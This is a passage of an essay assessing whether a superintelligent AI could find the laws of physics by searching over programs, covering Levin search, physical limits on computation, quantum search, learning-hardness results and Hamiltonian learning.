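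One commenter replied that a future quantum computer might have room for a simulation of our past, because the part of the universe that could have affected us is much smaller than the part we could still affect. The commenter granted that finding the right initial state could take exponential time. The author still doubted that any computer will ever determine, to five decimal places, the air temperature 500 feet above a given point on the ocean at the moment the apple hit Newton's head.

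The commenter also replied that the AI doesn't need an exact match. Someone who has no idea what a neighbour was thinking at noon yesterday can still say that some thoughts were more likely than others, and a superintelligence could keep refining such probabilities. The author accepted this. Matching the statistics doesn't always work, though. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are predictable, but in some systems the statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

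The post also suggests simulating patches of space and time, with boundary conditions that specify what crosses their edges. Physicists do something similar when they predict the motion of a pendulum in a vacuum chamber. They need its length, its starting angle and the local strength of gravity, but not the history of the Milky Way. This approach works well for a searcher who only wants the laws, because the simplicity premise then has to hold only for the laws and a description of one small region. But the searcher has to specify the region's contents directly, so a patch containing an apple and a camera again requires the defender's megabyte.

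### Whether our universe is on the list

The search can find the laws only if some program expresses them. Physicists usually write their laws with real numbers, and most real numbers have digits that no program can generate. Hutter replies that observations have limited precision, so a limited number of digits is enough. For a theory that depends smoothly on its constants, he says the number of bits each constant needs is about half the base-2 logarithm of the number of observations, plus a fixed amount. With a million observations, that is about 10 bits per constant, plus the fixed amount.

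Randomness seems a bigger obstacle, because no short program can print a truly random sequence. Schmidhuber describes a universe whose randomness is only apparent. A program calculates each state from the previous state and noise from a pseudorandom generator, a short routine whose output looks random. The universe's entire history, including every radioactive decay, then has a short description. He argues that neither quantum physics nor the uncertainty principle rules this out.

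Such a generator would probably have to coordinate distant events, which Schmidhuber allows for. Measurements on pairs of entangled particles rule out theories in which each particle carries its own hidden instructions, unless the instructions are correlated with the experimenters' choice of what to measure. There is no evidence that a generator exists, but failing to find a pattern is only weak evidence against one, because a good generator's output passes every practical test of randomness. Anyone who found the generator could predict the smoke detector's clicks. The search doesn't depend on the generator, because the computability premise requires only a program for the statistics.

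Until recently, it wasn't clear that a program could calculate even the statistics of the Standard Model. To calculate accurately when forces are strong, physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice. This works well for the force that holds atomic nuclei together. The weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, is harder to put on a lattice because it is chiral, meaning it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles.

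On a grid with spacing a, a particle's momentum p enters the equations as sin(ap)/a. For small p this is almost equal to p, as in the original theory. But the sine is also zero when p = π/a, so the grid contains an extra particle of the opposite handedness that the original theory lacks. The Nielsen-Ninomiya theorem shows that, under mild assumptions, particles on a grid always come in such pairs. *Chiral Lattice Gauge Theories from Symmetry Disentanglers* (January 2026) still described a solution in three dimensions of space and one of time as elusive, and *Gauge field flow for chiral gauge theories on a disk boundary* (June 2026) gave a similar assessment.

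In October, Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, offered a "candidate nonperturbative lattice definition of the Standard Model". Earlier methods had removed the extra particles but left undetermined a phase, a complex number of size 1, that has to vary consistently as the force fields change. Craig determines it by comparing the particles on finer and finer grids. Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, credits Craig with overcoming the difficulties and describes a variant that Hsu had also proposed. The variant puts only the force fields on the grid. A computer fills in the fields between the grid points, then calculates their effect on particles in continuous space. Witten credits one refinement, a way to make the filled-in fields smooth while keeping their exact values on the grid, to Anthropic's model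 Claude Opus 5.5.

On a finite grid, the calculation has finitely many variables, so Witten concludes that a computer could do it in principle. The usual Monte Carlo method, which samples possible fields at random in proportion to their weights, would fail because the weights aren't all positive, so they can't serve as probabilities. *Simulating a chiral gauge theory* (2026) reports what it calls the first simulation of a chiral theory that keeps the theory's symmetry exact, but the model it simulates is much simpler.

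The lack of a lattice version of the Standard Model was a reason to suspect that the model was uncomputable, but it wasn't proof. If the new constructions survive scrutiny, they remove that reason. They don't extend to gravity, because physicists have no accepted quantum theory of gravity to put on a lattice.

### Undecidability and the physics of computers

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues deny the computability premise in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025). They rely on results such as Gödel's theorem, which shows that if an algorithm can list a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. They argue that a theory of everything would be such a set of axioms, so some physical truths would be unprovable from it. They infer that no algorithm can fully describe nature, and therefore that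 our universe can't be a simulation.

*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) objects that undecidability limits what anyone can prove about a system but doesn't prevent a computer from running it. Its example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. No algorithm can determine whether every starting pattern will eventually die out, yet any laptop can calculate the next step. The search through candidate universes needs programs that generate observations, not proofs about what those programs will eventually do.

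The same distinction applies to examples from physics. The preprint of the paper by Faizal and colleagues cites work on the spectral gap, the energy difference between a material's lowest state and the next one up. No algorithm can decide, for every model of an infinitely large material, whether there is a gap. But a computer with enough time can calculate the energy levels of any finite piece to any desired precision.

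*Reply to “Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument”* answers that the argument is about reality itself, whatever humans can understand of it, and that some unprovable truths "will be actualized in the physical world". That last claim needs evidence. Refuting the computability premise would require identifying a physical process whose results, or their probabilities, no program can reproduce, and Gödel's theorem doesn't provide one. *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026), on the blog Against Professional Philosophy, objects that a theory that appeals to "non-algorithmic understanding" has stopped being physics.

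The physicist David Deutsch makes a different objection in the essay *It from Qubit*. Computers are physical objects, so the laws of physics determine what they can compute. Nothing in pure mathematics singles out the functions that Turing's machines can compute, and under other physical laws machines might compute different ones. Deutsch therefore thinks that explaining physics as the output of a program gets the explanation backwards.

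Deutsch's objection shows that the searcher has to decide, before it knows any physics, which operations the candidates may use. If the true law used an operation that no Turing machine can perform or imitate, it would be missing from the list, and the searcher could add it only if it already knew that such an operation was possible. Our universe could still be computable. Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, and an ordinary computer can calculate what a quantum computer would do, though usually far more slowly.

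## How much computation the search would take

If a program for our universe is on the list, a brute-force search will reach it after a finite number of steps. According to the compute premise, a physically possible machine could take that many. There are 2^L strings of L bits, and all the shorter strings together come to about the same number. A searcher with no idea which strings are promising therefore has to try something like 2^L programs before reaching a true program of length L. The cost is roughly

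number of steps = 2^L × t,

where t is the number of steps it takes to run one candidate and compare its output with the data. If every candidate takes a thousand times longer to run, the search takes a thousand times longer. Making the true program ten bits longer has about the same effect.

Many programs can produce the same universe, if only because anyone can add useless instructions to a program, but a theorem cited by Schmidhuber implies that this does little to speed up the search. If a machine guesses programs by tossing coins, its chance of hitting any program that produces a given output is about the same as its chance of hitting one of the shortest, apart from a constant factor that depends on the machine. This is because the longer programs, though more numerous, are each harder to guess.

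### Levin search and its constant factor

In practice, the searcher doesn't know t in advance, which the formula leaves out. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may be stuck or just slow. Levin search deals with this by running programs in phases, with a limit on each program's steps. In phase 1, each 1-bit program gets one step. In phase 2, each 1-bit program gets two steps and each 2-bit program gets one. In phase i, every program of up to i bits restarts and gets 2^(i − its length) steps.

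Phase i takes at most 2^i steps, because the programs' weights, which halve with each extra bit, add up to at most 1. All the phases up to and including phase i together take less than twice that. A program of L bits that needs t steps finishes in about phase L + log₂ t, so the search completes it within about 2^(L+1) × t steps. This is only twice the original formula, even though t isn't known in advance. For example, a 10-bit program that needs a million steps, a 20-bit program that needs a thousand and a 30-bit program that needs one all finish by phase 30, within about two billion steps.

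Schmidhuber's FAST algorithm adapts Levin search to generate every computable universe. It keeps this rationing but omits the test. He proves that no method of running all programs in turns has a better order of running time. FAST is slower than a universe's fastest program running alone by only "a constant factor independent of the universe's size".

That constant factor is 2^(L+1). It stays the same however much of the universe's history FAST generates, which is what matters to a mathematician comparing how running times grow, but for a searcher with a limited number of steps, it accounts for nearly all the computation. The simpler schedule described earlier, which gives the first program every second step, has a much larger constant, 2^(k+1), where k is the program's place in the list. A 20-bit program comes somewhere after the millionth place, so the simpler schedule slows it down by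 a factor of more than 2^1,000,000, while FAST slows it down by a factor of about two million.

Schmidhuber also points out that someone living in one of these universes could build a machine that runs FAST, and that this nesting need not cause a dramatic slowdown. But their machine would have the same constant factor and could run only as many steps as their physics allows.

Searches of this kind work when the answer is short. In Schmidhuber's earlier experiments, a randomised version tried programs in a simple machine-like language, with a cap on their running time, to find connection strengths for a small neural network. Using only a few training examples, it found networks that handled new cases extremely well on several toy problems. Schmidhuber reports that traditional learning methods could not match them.

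### The largest possible computer

Physics limits the number of steps that any machine can take. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, starts from a theorem of quantum mechanics by Margolus and Levitin. A system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change from one state into another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer can perform at most

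2E/(πħ) operations per second.

Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram computer that devoted all the energy in its mass to computing could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then runs proportionally slower. Real laptops are far slower because nearly all their energy stays in the mass of their particles instead of being used to compute, and because they use billions of electrons to store each bit. Lloyd does not claim that anyone will reach the limit.

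Lloyd's later paper, *Computational capacity of the universe*, applies the same theorem to all the matter whose light has had time to reach us. That matter could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, which is roughly the square of the ratio of the universe's age to the Planck time (5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds). Matter and radiation could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too, though Lloyd warns that confirming the larger figure will require a quantum theory of gravity.

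Each of these limits sets a maximum length for the programs the search could cover. The table assumes that running and checking a candidate takes a single operation, which is the most generous assumption possible. The figure for all computers is Lloyd's deliberately high estimate.

| Computer | Operations | Program length it could exhaust |
|---|---|---|
| An AI training run, at roughly the scale of the largest in 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 89 bits |
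| All computers in history, up to about 2001 | 2 × 10³¹ | about 104 bits |
| One-kilogram computer at the physical limit, for a year | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | about 193 bits |
| All matter in the observable universe since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | about 399 bits |

A program of 399 bits is about as long as 50 characters of text. Hutter's most optimistic guess was that a program for the laws of physics would be 16,000 bits long. Searching for a program of that length would require about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ trials. A computer made of the observable universe would have to run through its entire history about 10⁴⁶⁹⁶ times to complete them.

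Brute-force search is impossible even for some toy universes. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. Nine cells can form 512 patterns, so there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, rules of this general type, far too many for any machine to try. But the actual rule depends only on whether the cell is alive and how many of its neighbours are. That makes 18 cases and 262,144 possible rules, which a laptop can go through easily. Limiting the search to these rules makes it a guided search, because it relies on an assumption about what the rule is like.

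The conclusion doesn't depend much on the details of Lloyd's estimate. If the estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand, the search could find laws only 10 bits longer. If some undiscovered physics allowed 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many operations, the gain would be about 3,300 bits, which would still leave the search far short of 16,000 bits. The compute premise is therefore false for brute-force search unless the laws are far shorter than anyone has suggested.

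### What a quantum computer would add

Lloyd's limit is on the number of operations, and a quantum computer can search a list with fewer operations than an ordinary computer. *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) gives a method for finding the one item that meets some condition in an unsorted list of N items. The method takes about √N steps, whereas an ordinary computer has to examine half the items on average.

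A quantum computer can be in a combination of many states at once. Each state has an amplitude, and the square of its size is the probability of finding the computer in that state. Grover's method begins by giving all N candidates the same amplitude, 1/√N. It then repeats two operations. The first tests the candidates and reverses the sign of the amplitude of the one that passes. The second reflects every amplitude about the average, so an amplitude below the average ends up equally far above it.

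With four candidates, every amplitude starts at 1/2. Reversing the sign of the right candidate's amplitude makes it −1/2 and lowers the average to 1/4. Reflecting each amplitude about that average turns the −1/2 into 1 and the other three into 0, so one round finds the answer with certainty. In a long list of N candidates, each round at first adds about 2/√N to the right candidate's amplitude, and about 0.79 × √N rounds bring its probability close to 1. More rounds would reduce it again. A list of about a million candidates takes about 800 rounds, while an ordinary computer would need half a million tries on average.

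Taking a square root halves the exponent, so Grover's method can search programs twice as long in the same number of steps. With 10¹²⁰ steps, it could search every program up to about 800 bits long. Finding the 16,000-bit law would still take about 10²⁴⁰⁸ steps. Grover cites a proof by Bennett and colleagues that every quantum method needs a number of steps proportional to √N if it knows nothing about the list's structure. Zalka strengthens this result in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, showing that no other method has a higher chance of success after the same number of tests.

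Even 800 bits is too high, because it assumes that one machine performs all 10¹²⁰ steps in sequence. Zalka proves that S quantum computers running for T steps can cover only about S × T² candidates, no more than if each machine searched its own part of the list. By Lloyd's formula, the universe is about 10⁶⁰ Planck times old. If no operation can take less than one Planck time, no machine can have performed more than about 10⁶⁰ steps in sequence, so the 10¹²⁰ operations must be spread over at least 10⁶⁰ machines. Together they would cover about 10¹⁸⁰ candidates, or lengths up to about 600 bits.

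Zalka's proof applies to a searcher who can only run the test repeatedly and can't learn anything by examining how it works. If the searcher can use structure in the problem, the bound doesn't apply.

### The time to run each candidate

All these figures assume that a candidate takes one operation to run and check. Simulating a universe like ours in full would take far more. Lloyd notes that 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits is also the least that a quantum computer would need to simulate our universe's history. A computer that used all the matter in the universe throughout its history could therefore run only one such candidate. At 10¹²⁰ operations per candidate, the total for a 16,000-bit law rises from 10⁴⁸¹⁶ operations to about 10⁴⁹³⁶.

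The astrophysicist Franco Vazza reaches a similar conclusion by calculating energy in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), which tests the idea that we live in a simulation. He calculates that the visible universe could hold at most 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits of information down to the Planck scale. He then multiplies this by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Just storing the starting state would therefore take 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ ergs, more than 10³⁰ times the energy in the visible universe, which is about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ergs.

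Vazza's calculation is less secure than Lloyd's count of operations. It assumes that the computation must erase bits, which takes energy, but Lloyd recounts Charles Bennett's 1973 proof that any computation can use only reversible operations, which in principle need not give off heat. Vazza accepts that reversible computing is possible but replies that correcting errors always involves erasing something. His result also depends on storing every detail that could exist at the Planck scale. If Lloyd's 10⁹⁰ bits are enough, the same method gives about 2.6 × 10⁷⁴ ergs, roughly a ten-thousandth of the energy available. The machine could then store the starting state but would run out of energy after rewriting its memory about ten thousand times.

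Simulating even part of the universe could take a great deal of energy or time. Vazza calculates that storing a simulation of the Earth alone at the Planck scale would take about as much energy as would be released by converting all the stars of a globular cluster into energy. Storing a coarser simulation would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. This version resolves only the smallest distances that experiments have probed, about 10⁻²¹ centimetres, a limit Vazza takes from high-energy neutrinos that pass through the Earth. But even on a computer made from a tiny black hole, which he treats as the fastest design possible, simulating one second of the Earth's history at this resolution would take at least 4 × 10¹³ seconds, or more than a million years.

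Edge and Brown (2026) replied to Vazza in a commentary with the same title as his paper. A blog post about the reply, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, accepts that a universe like ours cannot simulate a similar one, but objects that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument about simulated worlds doesn't require the simulators to share our physics. Vazza explores that possibility himself by generating a million imaginary universes with randomly altered constants. In some of them, a civilisation could run the coarse simulation of Earth in real time on a reasonable amount of power. But an AI would have to search from inside our universe, so the limit that both sides accept still applies to it.

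### Testing laws on small systems

A searcher who only wants the laws can test candidate programs on small systems. A computer can calculate the path of a falling weight or a planet's orbit in well under a million operations. A million is about 2²⁰, so a universe-sized computer that used a million operations on each candidate could test every program up to about 379 bits long. Most wrong candidates would need even fewer operations. If a program's output has nothing to do with the data, each bit has an even chance of being wrong, so the searcher can discard the program after checking two bits on average.

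Small tests therefore reduce t from 10¹²⁰ to a million or less. They don't reduce the factor 2^L, because the searcher still has to check every candidate, and each check takes at least one operation. For the 16,000-bit law, the total falls from 10⁴⁹³⁶ operations to about 10⁴⁸²².

A small test can make the search harder if it makes the program longer. If the rules for an apple and a camera take up a megabyte, as one forum participant guessed, there are about 10 to the power 2.4 million programs of that length. The search would be much easier with a table of planetary positions, because someone has already shortened the program by removing the effects of the telescope, the weather and the Earth's own motion from the data. A machine that starts from raw video would have to do that work itself.

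### What self-improvement can change

Supporters of the argument may answer that calculations based on today's computers underestimate what machines that design better machines could do. Recursive self-improvement could well make computers much faster, but a brute-force search would then cover only slightly longer programs. Each doubling of the number of operations lets the search cover programs one bit longer, so multiplying the number by 10³⁰ adds about 100 bits.

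Going from a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations to the 10¹²⁰ of the whole universe takes about 310 doublings. That would take 26 years if AI systems doubled their computing power every month, or about ten months if they doubled it every day. Either way, the search could then reach laws of 399 bits, up from 89, and no matter would be left to turn into computers. A 16,000-bit law would need another 15,600 doublings. The pace of self-improvement affects only how soon the search hits this limit, so even the strongest evidence that AI systems are speeding up AI research would not show that a brute-force search is feasible.

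A self-improving AI could also develop a better search method. Ruling out half the candidates without running them helps as much as doubling the computer's speed, and physics doesn't limit how many times a method can halve the number of candidates. To bring a 16,000-bit law within reach of a universe-sized computer, the method would have to rule out all but one in every 10⁴⁶⁹⁶ candidates.

A good notation can greatly shorten the formulas a search has to cover. Einstein's equation for gravity takes fewer than a dozen symbols if its constants are combined into one letter. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, including ones for the curvature of space-time and the density of energy, every formula of 12 symbols could be written in 72 bits. There are about 5 × 10²¹ such formulas. A computer that could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations could test them all, using about 100,000 operations on each.

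The bits saved in this way have moved into the alphabet's definitions, which take up two of the three pages in Hutter's sketch of the laws. Mathematicians needed centuries to find definitions that make the equations so short, often without knowing which ones physicists would need. An AI that inherits this mathematics starts with most of the work done. Without it, the AI would face another search, and the formula 2^L × t gives the amount of computation for that search only if it is also brute force. The self-improvement premise is plausible only if AI systems can invent such concepts much faster than people have.

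### Minds inside the candidates

Yudkowsky's moral worry in *That Alien Message* about the sentient beings inside the ideal search also applies, on a smaller scale, to a search on a physically possible machine. Such a search could run only finitely many programs for a finite time, and most of them would stop almost immediately. For example, in a phase of 2³⁹⁹ steps, Levin search runs a 399-bit program for one step, which is too short for anyone to live in the universe it simulates.

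The shortest programs are worrying because they run longest. In the same phase, a 100-bit program gets 2²⁹⁹ steps, or about 10⁹⁰. Bostrom estimated in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) that 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations would be enough to simulate the entire mental history of humankind. Nobody knows whether any 100-bit program produces living things, but if one does, the search would run it for more than enough steps to get to them.

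The searcher could not easily avoid such programs, either. Schmidhuber remarks that whoever runs all the universes may be unable to recognise the life in them. In his view, recognising something as alive means relating it to what one already knows, so an observer would probably miss creatures that have too little in common with itself, and the bits representing their lives would look like noise.

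In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses a related danger he calls "mind crime". He imagines a machine that creates trillions of conscious simulations of people to study human psychology, then destroys them once it has nothing more to learn from them. People outside might never notice the harm, because it happens entirely inside the computer. A brute-force search would destroy its simulated inhabitants in much the same way, since it deletes a universe as soon as one bit of its output fails to match. Both cases assume that a simulated mind can be conscious, which some philosophers deny. A search that tests its candidate laws only on pendulums and falling apples avoids the problem, because nobody lives in those simulations.

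## Whether a cleverer search could avoid the enumeration

Defenders of the webcam claim can answer that a superintelligence would use structure in the data to skip almost all of the 2^16,000 programs, as Yudkowsky's imaginary physicists did with their grids. This is their best reply, and showing that brute-force search is impossible doesn't refute it. But the reply requires that the data contain the answer, that an efficient method for extracting it exists, and that the searcher can find that method.

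"Efficient" here means that the number of steps is polynomial, so it grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³, rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

### Short rules that no known method can learn

Suppose a universe's law uses AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, to turn each 128-bit block into the next with a fixed 128-bit key. AES can be written in a few hundred lines of code, so the law is short. A wrong key has only about one chance in 2¹²⁸ of turning an observed block into the right successor. One pair of successive blocks therefore rules out nearly all the keys, and a second pair almost certainly leaves only the true one.

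A few hundred bits of data are therefore enough to determine the key, but the best published attacks are only a few times faster than trying all of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer that tested 5 × 10²⁶ keys, one for each operation in a very large AI training run, would have about a one in 700 billion chance of finding the right one.

Cryptographers design such rules to behave like a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the key can calculate its outputs quickly, but to everyone else they look random. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in the 1980s how to build one from any secure generator that stretches a short random string to twice its length. The calculation feeds the key to the generator and keeps the left half of the result if the first bit of the input is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then feeds that half back in and uses the second bit to select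 the next half, and so on until the input runs out. Anyone who could predict an unseen output noticeably better than chance, even after seeing the outputs for inputs of their choice, could also tell the generator's strings from random ones. A searcher in such a universe therefore couldn't avoid the enumeration by doing experiments.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant then showed that much simpler rules can be as hard to learn. If certain large numbers are hard to factor, no efficient method can learn every small logical formula from examples. This holds even if the method only has to predict slightly better than a coin toss and can express its answer in any form, so a better notation wouldn't help.

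All this assumes that secure cryptography exists, which nobody has proved. A large quantum computer could factor the numbers quickly, but cryptographers can also base pseudorandom functions on a problem called Learning With Errors, which nobody knows how to solve quickly even with a quantum computer. If these functions are secure, a universe could satisfy both the simplicity premise and the evidence premise and still have a law that no feasible search would find.

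There is little reason to think that our universe is like this. In a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit gives outputs as useless as a random key's, so the searcher never learns that it is close. Under the laws that physicists know, the searcher can tell when it is close. If its value for the strength of gravity is 1 percent too high, its prediction for the apple's acceleration will also be 1 percent too high, and the searcher can correct the value.

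### Fitting equations to measurements

Other negative results, which involve NP-hard problems, come closer to what physicists do. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, as with a jigsaw puzzle, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any of them. An efficient method for one NP-hard problem would give efficient methods for all of NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

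Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, consider an experimenter who has complete snapshots of a system, each specifying how every possible starting state will have changed after a time t. The law is a matrix L, a square table of numbers, and the snapshot is the matrix e^(Lt). To recover L, the experimenter has to take a logarithm of the snapshot, and a matrix can have infinitely many logarithms. Similarly, a photograph of a clock's hand doesn't show how many times the hand has gone round.

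A large system is like a clock with many hands, and only some combinations of whole turns give a possible law. For instance, a possible law can't make any probability negative. Cubitt and colleagues prove that such conditions can encode a logic puzzle already known to be NP-hard. Each true-or-false variable in the puzzle corresponds to a hand that has made either one extra turn or none, so 100 variables give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Finding a valid law therefore solves the puzzle. The result holds for both classical and quantum systems and doesn't depend on unrealistic precision.

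They present it as true for any amount of data, but the ambiguity arises only if the snapshots are too far apart. A second photograph, taken before the hand has gone all the way round, would remove it. An experimenter who can take a snapshot soon enough after the start can get L almost directly by dividing the change by the elapsed time. *Out-of-control Hamiltonian Learning* (2026) lists this among the established ways to measure the interactions in a quantum system.

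Cubitt and colleagues also limit what their proof implies for fundamental physics. It covers the equations that describe systems in ordinary experiments, including the effects of outside noise, but fundamental theories may have to satisfy further conditions that make them simpler. The researchers say that the systems we encounter are usually much easier to analyse, and ask whether some physical principle rules out the intractable ones.

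A similar proof exists for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of data. The proof in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) needs only one data point and formulas that use only addition. For example, if x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9 and x₃ = 20, then x₃ + x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₁ gives 44, but no such formula gives 43. This is easy to check for three small numbers, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for hundreds of large ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, reach the same conclusion from a problem about networks.

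A problem with a single data point is a poor model of physics, though. With three suitable measurements of the same three variables, school algebra would be enough to find how often each one occurs in the sum. The problem in the proof is hard partly because there is so little data.

### Structure that experiments can't detect

The defender's reply works only if the searcher can notice structure. *Random unitaries in extremely low depth* (Schuster, Haferkamp and Huang, 2024) shows that some quantum systems have structure that efficient experiments cannot detect, if the Learning With Errors problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. The paper studies circuits that act on a row of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, in layers of operations on neighbouring qubits. Building an operation picked at random from all possible ones would take a number of layers that grows exponentially with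 the number of qubits. Under the same assumption, the paper proves that no efficient experiment can distinguish such an operation from circuits whose number of layers grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of qubits.

An observer can detect that an ordinary circuit has few layers, because changing the first input bit doesn't affect the distant output bits. In a quantum circuit, the evidence that the change didn't travel far can end up in properties that the observer's measurement almost certainly misses, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow an observer to measure every property of a system at once.

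An observer may therefore be unable to tell whether only neighbouring qubits interact or weak long-range interactions also exist. This is hard for every experiment that only runs the system forwards, but easy for one that can also run it backwards. The abstract of *Random unitaries in extremely low depth*, as published in 2025, describes evolution time, causal structure and phases of matter as "provably hard to learn", though the proof depends on the assumption about Learning With Errors.

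These circuits can apply a different operation in every layer, whereas the laws of physics, as far as anyone knows, stay the same. The difference matters because a system can never look random if its law is fixed and each interaction involves only a few particles, as Cui, Schuster and colleagues (2025) prove in *Random unitaries from Hamiltonian dynamics*. Their test prepares two copies of the system in the same simple state, lets both run for the same time, and measures the same randomly chosen local property on each. After a truly random operation, the two results would agree about half the time. Under a fixed local law they agree slightly more often, because energy is conserved and the copies' starting energy must therefore still affect some of their local properties.

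In a chain of n qubits where each interaction involves q neighbours, the signal is at least about 1/(12^q × n). Each extra qubit in an interaction can therefore make the signal twelve times weaker. If q grows faster than the logarithm of n, a fixed law can look random too, even after a short time. Cui and colleagues note that such laws are uncommon in nature, where interactions in almost all systems involve a small, fixed number of particles.

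The same restriction matters for recognising phases of matter. *Hardness of recognizing phases of matter* (2025) extends the hardness results to a large share of the known phases, but the hard-to-recognise states have several unusual properties. It is still unknown how hard recognition is for the lowest-energy states of ordinary local systems.

### Learning a law one piece at a time

The most encouraging results for a guided search come from Hamiltonian learning. A Hamiltonian describes a quantum system's energy and determines how the system changes over time. Specifying one for 50 qubits can take about 10³⁰ independent numbers, but a few assumptions greatly reduce that count.

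| What the searcher assumes | Numbers left to learn |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond quantum mechanics | about 10³⁰ |
| Qubits interact only in pairs | 11,175 |
| The qubits form a chain and only neighbours interact | 591 |
| The law is also the same everywhere along the chain | 12 |

Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued in 2017 that the known laws of physics have all three of these properties. The laws have low order, meaning that only a few quantities are multiplied together in each term. They are also local and have symmetries, such as being the same in every place. Lin and his co-authors used this to explain why neural networks do so well on data from the physical world, even though networks of a reasonable size can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

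Fewer numbers would not help much if the searcher still had to try every combination. With 10 bits for each of the 591 numbers, there would be about 10¹⁷⁷⁹ candidate laws. But an experimenter can measure the numbers separately, so the total work is the sum of the work for each number rather than the product. A lock with ten dials takes up to ten billion tries if the only feedback is whether it opens, but at most a hundred if each dial clicks at the right digit.

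*Learning Many-Body Hamiltonians Using a Local Probe* (2026) gives a method that does this for a chain of qubits even if the experimenter can measure only one of them. Fast control pulses on all the qubits cancel some interactions to isolate others, so the experimenter can determine many at once. At a fixed precision, the system's total running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain. A chain of 100 qubits would take about twice as long as one of 50, although the number of candidate laws is roughly squared.

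The time needed also grows only in proportion to the precision, a scaling physicists call the Heisenberg limit. Older methods needed a hundred times as long for a tenfold gain in precision. *Hamiltonian Learning and Certification via Eigenphase Engineering* (2026) describes a method that reaches the limit while intervening almost as rarely as is theoretically possible. Some intervention is necessary, since *Out-of-control Hamiltonian Learning* cites a proof that an experimenter without control over the system can't reach the limit in general. A webcam has no control over what it films, so it would probably have to watch for longer.

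The effort is polynomial only if each interaction involves few particles. Chen, Li and Slote (2025) prove in *Lower Bounds for Learning Hamiltonians from Time Evolution* that if an interaction can involve up to k of n qubits, the running time or the number of interventions must grow at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k. Among 100 qubits there are 4,950 pairs but about 17 trillion groups of ten. The bound holds even if the experimenter already knows every number in the law except one.

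Hamiltonian learning also starts from a great deal of physics. The experimenter knows that quantum mechanics is true, which objects are the qubits, and how to prepare and measure them, and only has to fill in the numbers in a law whose form is already known. With the falling apple, the searcher has to discover the form of the law, without being told which features of the pixels correspond to particles or forces. These results show that finding a law thousands of bits long need not take 2 to the power of thousands of steps, but the method works because people supplied the structure.

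### Hassabis's conjecture

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, suspects that natural systems nearly always have such structure. In his Nobel lecture he conjectured that a "classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one, can efficiently find and model any pattern that nature contains or could produce. He explains his reasons in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, where he also says that he meant to be a little provocative.

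Hassabis's main evidence is DeepMind's own work. A protein could have about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and the board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, which is far too many to enumerate. Yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo beat the best human players, because each had learned a model that guided its search. Real proteins fold in milliseconds, which suggests that there is a short route to the answer. He thinks such routes exist because natural things have been through a kind of selection, which he calls "survival of the stablest". Evolution shapes living things, weathering shapes mountains, and only stable orbits last. What survives isn't random, so a neural network can learn its pattern and follow gradients towards the solution.

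He allows for exceptions. Factoring large numbers may have no pattern to learn, in which case it might require a quantum computer, and chaotic systems could be difficult too. He considers cellular automata a borderline case, but thinks a computer could model most of them just by running them forwards.

That last remark shows why the conjecture doesn't settle the question about laws. Running an automaton forwards requires its rule, which is what the searcher is trying to find. Selection also explains the order in what the laws produce, but as far as anyone knows, it did not produce the laws themselves. Even in the protein example, AlphaFold relied on many thousands of shapes that laboratories had already determined.

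The exceptions may also be larger than Hassabis suggests. If a quantum computer can run the shallow circuits that Schuster and colleagues describe, then a physical system can produce patterns that no efficient learner can tell from noise, assuming that Learning With Errors is hard. The conjecture could still be true of what is found in nature without human design, but it would then need an independent explanation of why such processes don't occur there. A fixed law with local interactions would be part of that explanation.

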